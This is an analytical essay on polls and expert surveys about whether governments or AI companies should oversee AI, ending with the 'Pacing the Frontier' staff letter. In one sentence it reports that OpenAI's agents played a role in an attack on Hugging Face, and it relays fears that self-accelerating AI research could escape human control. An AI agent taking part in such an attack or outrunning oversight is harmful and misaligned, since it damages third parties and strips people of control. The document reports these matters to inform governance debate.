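Many people who would give the government the final say doubt it will do the job well. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked Americans how much confidence they had in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively" and in companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" (chart in *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 67% of the 5,119 adults surveyed had little or no confidence in the government and 59% had little or none in the companies.

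The Pew and Verasight findings are compatible, because Pew asked about each institution separately and Verasight asked people to choose between them. A voter who expects officials to regulate badly may still prefer them to a company, because she can vote against the politicians who appointed them.

Trust in the government also depends on who runs it. Between 2024 and 2026, as a Republican replaced a Democrat as president, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74% (Pew Research Center, 2026). When pollsters ask whether "the government" should decide, they are partly asking about the president. An independent standards board might keep people's trust through a change of president, but pollsters rarely offer that option.

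The research organisation RAND offered a wider choice in March and April 2025. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that it asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The options were:

- the US government;
- a foreign government;
- private firms;
- a public-private partnership;
- a multinational partnership;
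- no oversight;
- none of the above.

"None of the above" was the most popular answer, followed by the two kinds of partnership. Operating a model is different from regulating one, so the result is only indirect evidence of who respondents think should set standards.

Respondents also rated, from 1 to 10, how important it was for a responsible body to monitor the most capable AI. Sargent and colleagues estimate that each extra point raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%, and lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9%. Worry about China taking the lead, the usual argument for leaving companies alone, made people slightly more likely to choose private firms, but also slightly more likely to choose the US government.

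Anthropic, itself an AI company, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and also found little trust in AI companies. Only 15% trusted them to make decisions about developing and using AI, according to Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*. Anthropic (2026) reported that more than 70% supported government intervention in AI. These results reflect badly on the industry, but they also support Anthropic's political campaign for regulation.

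Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which compares surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that trust in government to regulate AI is highest in Southeast Asia and lower in North America and Europe. American polls can't show what people in other countries would accept, although an American model could harm them too.

### How the question changes the answer

Verasight ran a small wording experiment on Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Half the respondents read a version that named Sanders, and the other half read one that attributed the proposal to an unnamed senator. Support was 64% with Sanders's name and 69% without it. Among Republicans, it was 48% with his name and 59% without it. The proposal concerns ownership, not safety, but the random assignment makes this better evidence of a wording effect than a comparison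 of two separate polls.

Verasight also found that 81% of respondents supported letting the federal government block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk", while 49% would give the government the final say. Most of that gap may be because only the question about the final say had a "not sure" option. Among people who chose a side on that question, 77% chose the government. The question about blocking also left out the hardest part of the decision, which is determining whether a system poses a risk. In June, Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about whether Fable 5 posed a serious risk.

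When Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge that model's safety, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. The other 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation, which was sensible because the department hadn't published its reasons.

The same pollster can get quite different results by wording a question differently. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 47% of respondents had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 67% in February 2026. Pew asked about "trust" in one survey and "confidence" in the other, but opinions may also have changed between the surveys, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

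### What experts agreed on in 2023

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to take a survey on what AI companies should do, and 51 answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Of the 51 respondents, 25 came from AI companies, 13 from universities and 13 from non-profits and think tanks.

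Each expert rated up to 50 statements about what "AGI labs should" do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A majority agreed with each statement except one, and the average rating was 1.39. Ninety-eight percent at least somewhat agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits.

Company staff gave higher ratings overall (1.54) than people from universities (1.16) or civil society (1.36). But they gave an average rating of 0.5 to the statement that companies should notify a government before releasing a powerful model, compared with 1.5 from academics and 1.0 from civil society. The groups were small, so this difference could easily be chance, and Schuett and colleagues did not find it statistically significant.

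None of the survey's 50 statements said that a government should set risk thresholds or approve releases. One implied that companies decide how much risk to take, since it said they should publish their views on AGI's risks, including "the level of risk they are willing to take". When the researchers asked what was missing, one suggestion was that companies involve the public and civil society groups in deciding how much risk is acceptable. The survey therefore shows support for outside testing and information sharing but provides no evidence about who should have final authority.

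Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. An expert could support "third-party model audits" while opposing an audit whose auditor the company chooses and pays. The researchers also acknowledge that their sample probably favoured experts they already knew. The survey took place before any company had published a frontier safety framework, and some respondents have since changed jobs. Chris Meserole, for example, took part while at the Brookings Institution and now runs the Frontier Model Forum.

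### The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Amodei, who published a separate essay with a similar title in September, signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

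In an open letter, frontier lab employees warned that AI systems that do AI research could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

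The statement does not call for a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. It also doesn't specify who would decide when to use the tools, so people who want an industry body, an American agency or an international organisation to decide could all sign it.

The comments that 70 signatories added show how much they disagreed. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, an unofficial copy of the list, includes these views:

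- John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.
- Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation now, because the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary commitments alone.
- Prakash Murugesan of Meta wrote that no single private entity should be trusted with the guardrails, and wanted scientists, engineers and accountable government leaders to decide on them.
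- Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI opposed regulatory capture and was also wary of how any government might use such powerful technology.

The signatories are not a representative sample of AI company staff. Of those who signed, 533, or 47%, came from Anthropic, while 191 came from Google, a far larger company. Nobody knows how many employees read the statement and decided not to sign. Those who signed knew their names would appear beside those of senior executives, which may have encouraged some and pressured others, although nearly a quarter signed anonymously.

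The companies also had some influence over what their staff endorsed. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also endorsed the statement, which called for coordination across the whole industry. That would disadvantage each company less than slowing down alone.

The letter is more useful as testimony about competition than as a measure of how many people hold a view. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety", and others described similar pressure. They see this pressure from inside, and describing it in public does not help their employers. Their accounts support the argument that a company with final authority over its own releases will find it hard to be cautious.

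Company staff also want their employers to resist the government on some issues. Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed another letter urging their companies to resist pressure from the American military to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. An employee could reasonably sign both letters, wanting governments to be able to slow a dangerous race but not to force companies to supply AI for mass surveillance.

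### Which risks people accept, and from whom

In Verasight's survey, 89% of respondents wanted independent reviews of the most powerful AI systems before release. That support doesn't show that the reviews would work. Most of Gujarat's residents might well have supported compulsory pollution audits too, but auditors under the old system failed to report most violations of the limit for airborne particles.

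Polls are better evidence of which dangers people most want to avoid. In Verasight's poll, 51% of respondents were very concerned about AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure and 48% about biological or chemical weapons, but only 25% were very concerned about America falling behind China. In the Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development. These answers suggest that many Americans would rather standards be somewhat too strict than too lenient.

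These surveys don't measure how much delay people would accept for a given gain in safety. A more useful survey would put figures on a specific choice, such as faster medical research against a small added risk of an epidemic, and could vary them until respondents changed their minds. Because few people have thought about such choices, a citizens' assembly that first questioned developers and outside testers might give more considered answers.

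Public opinion can also show whose decisions people are likely to accept. Sargent and colleagues argue that people may resist even a technically sound system if they distrust the institution that runs it. A legislature could therefore ask people about realistic institutions, such as a federal agency, a board with public members or an international body, and specify who would appoint the members and who could overrule them. Technical experts would still have to establish whether the epidemic risk from a particular model was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000.
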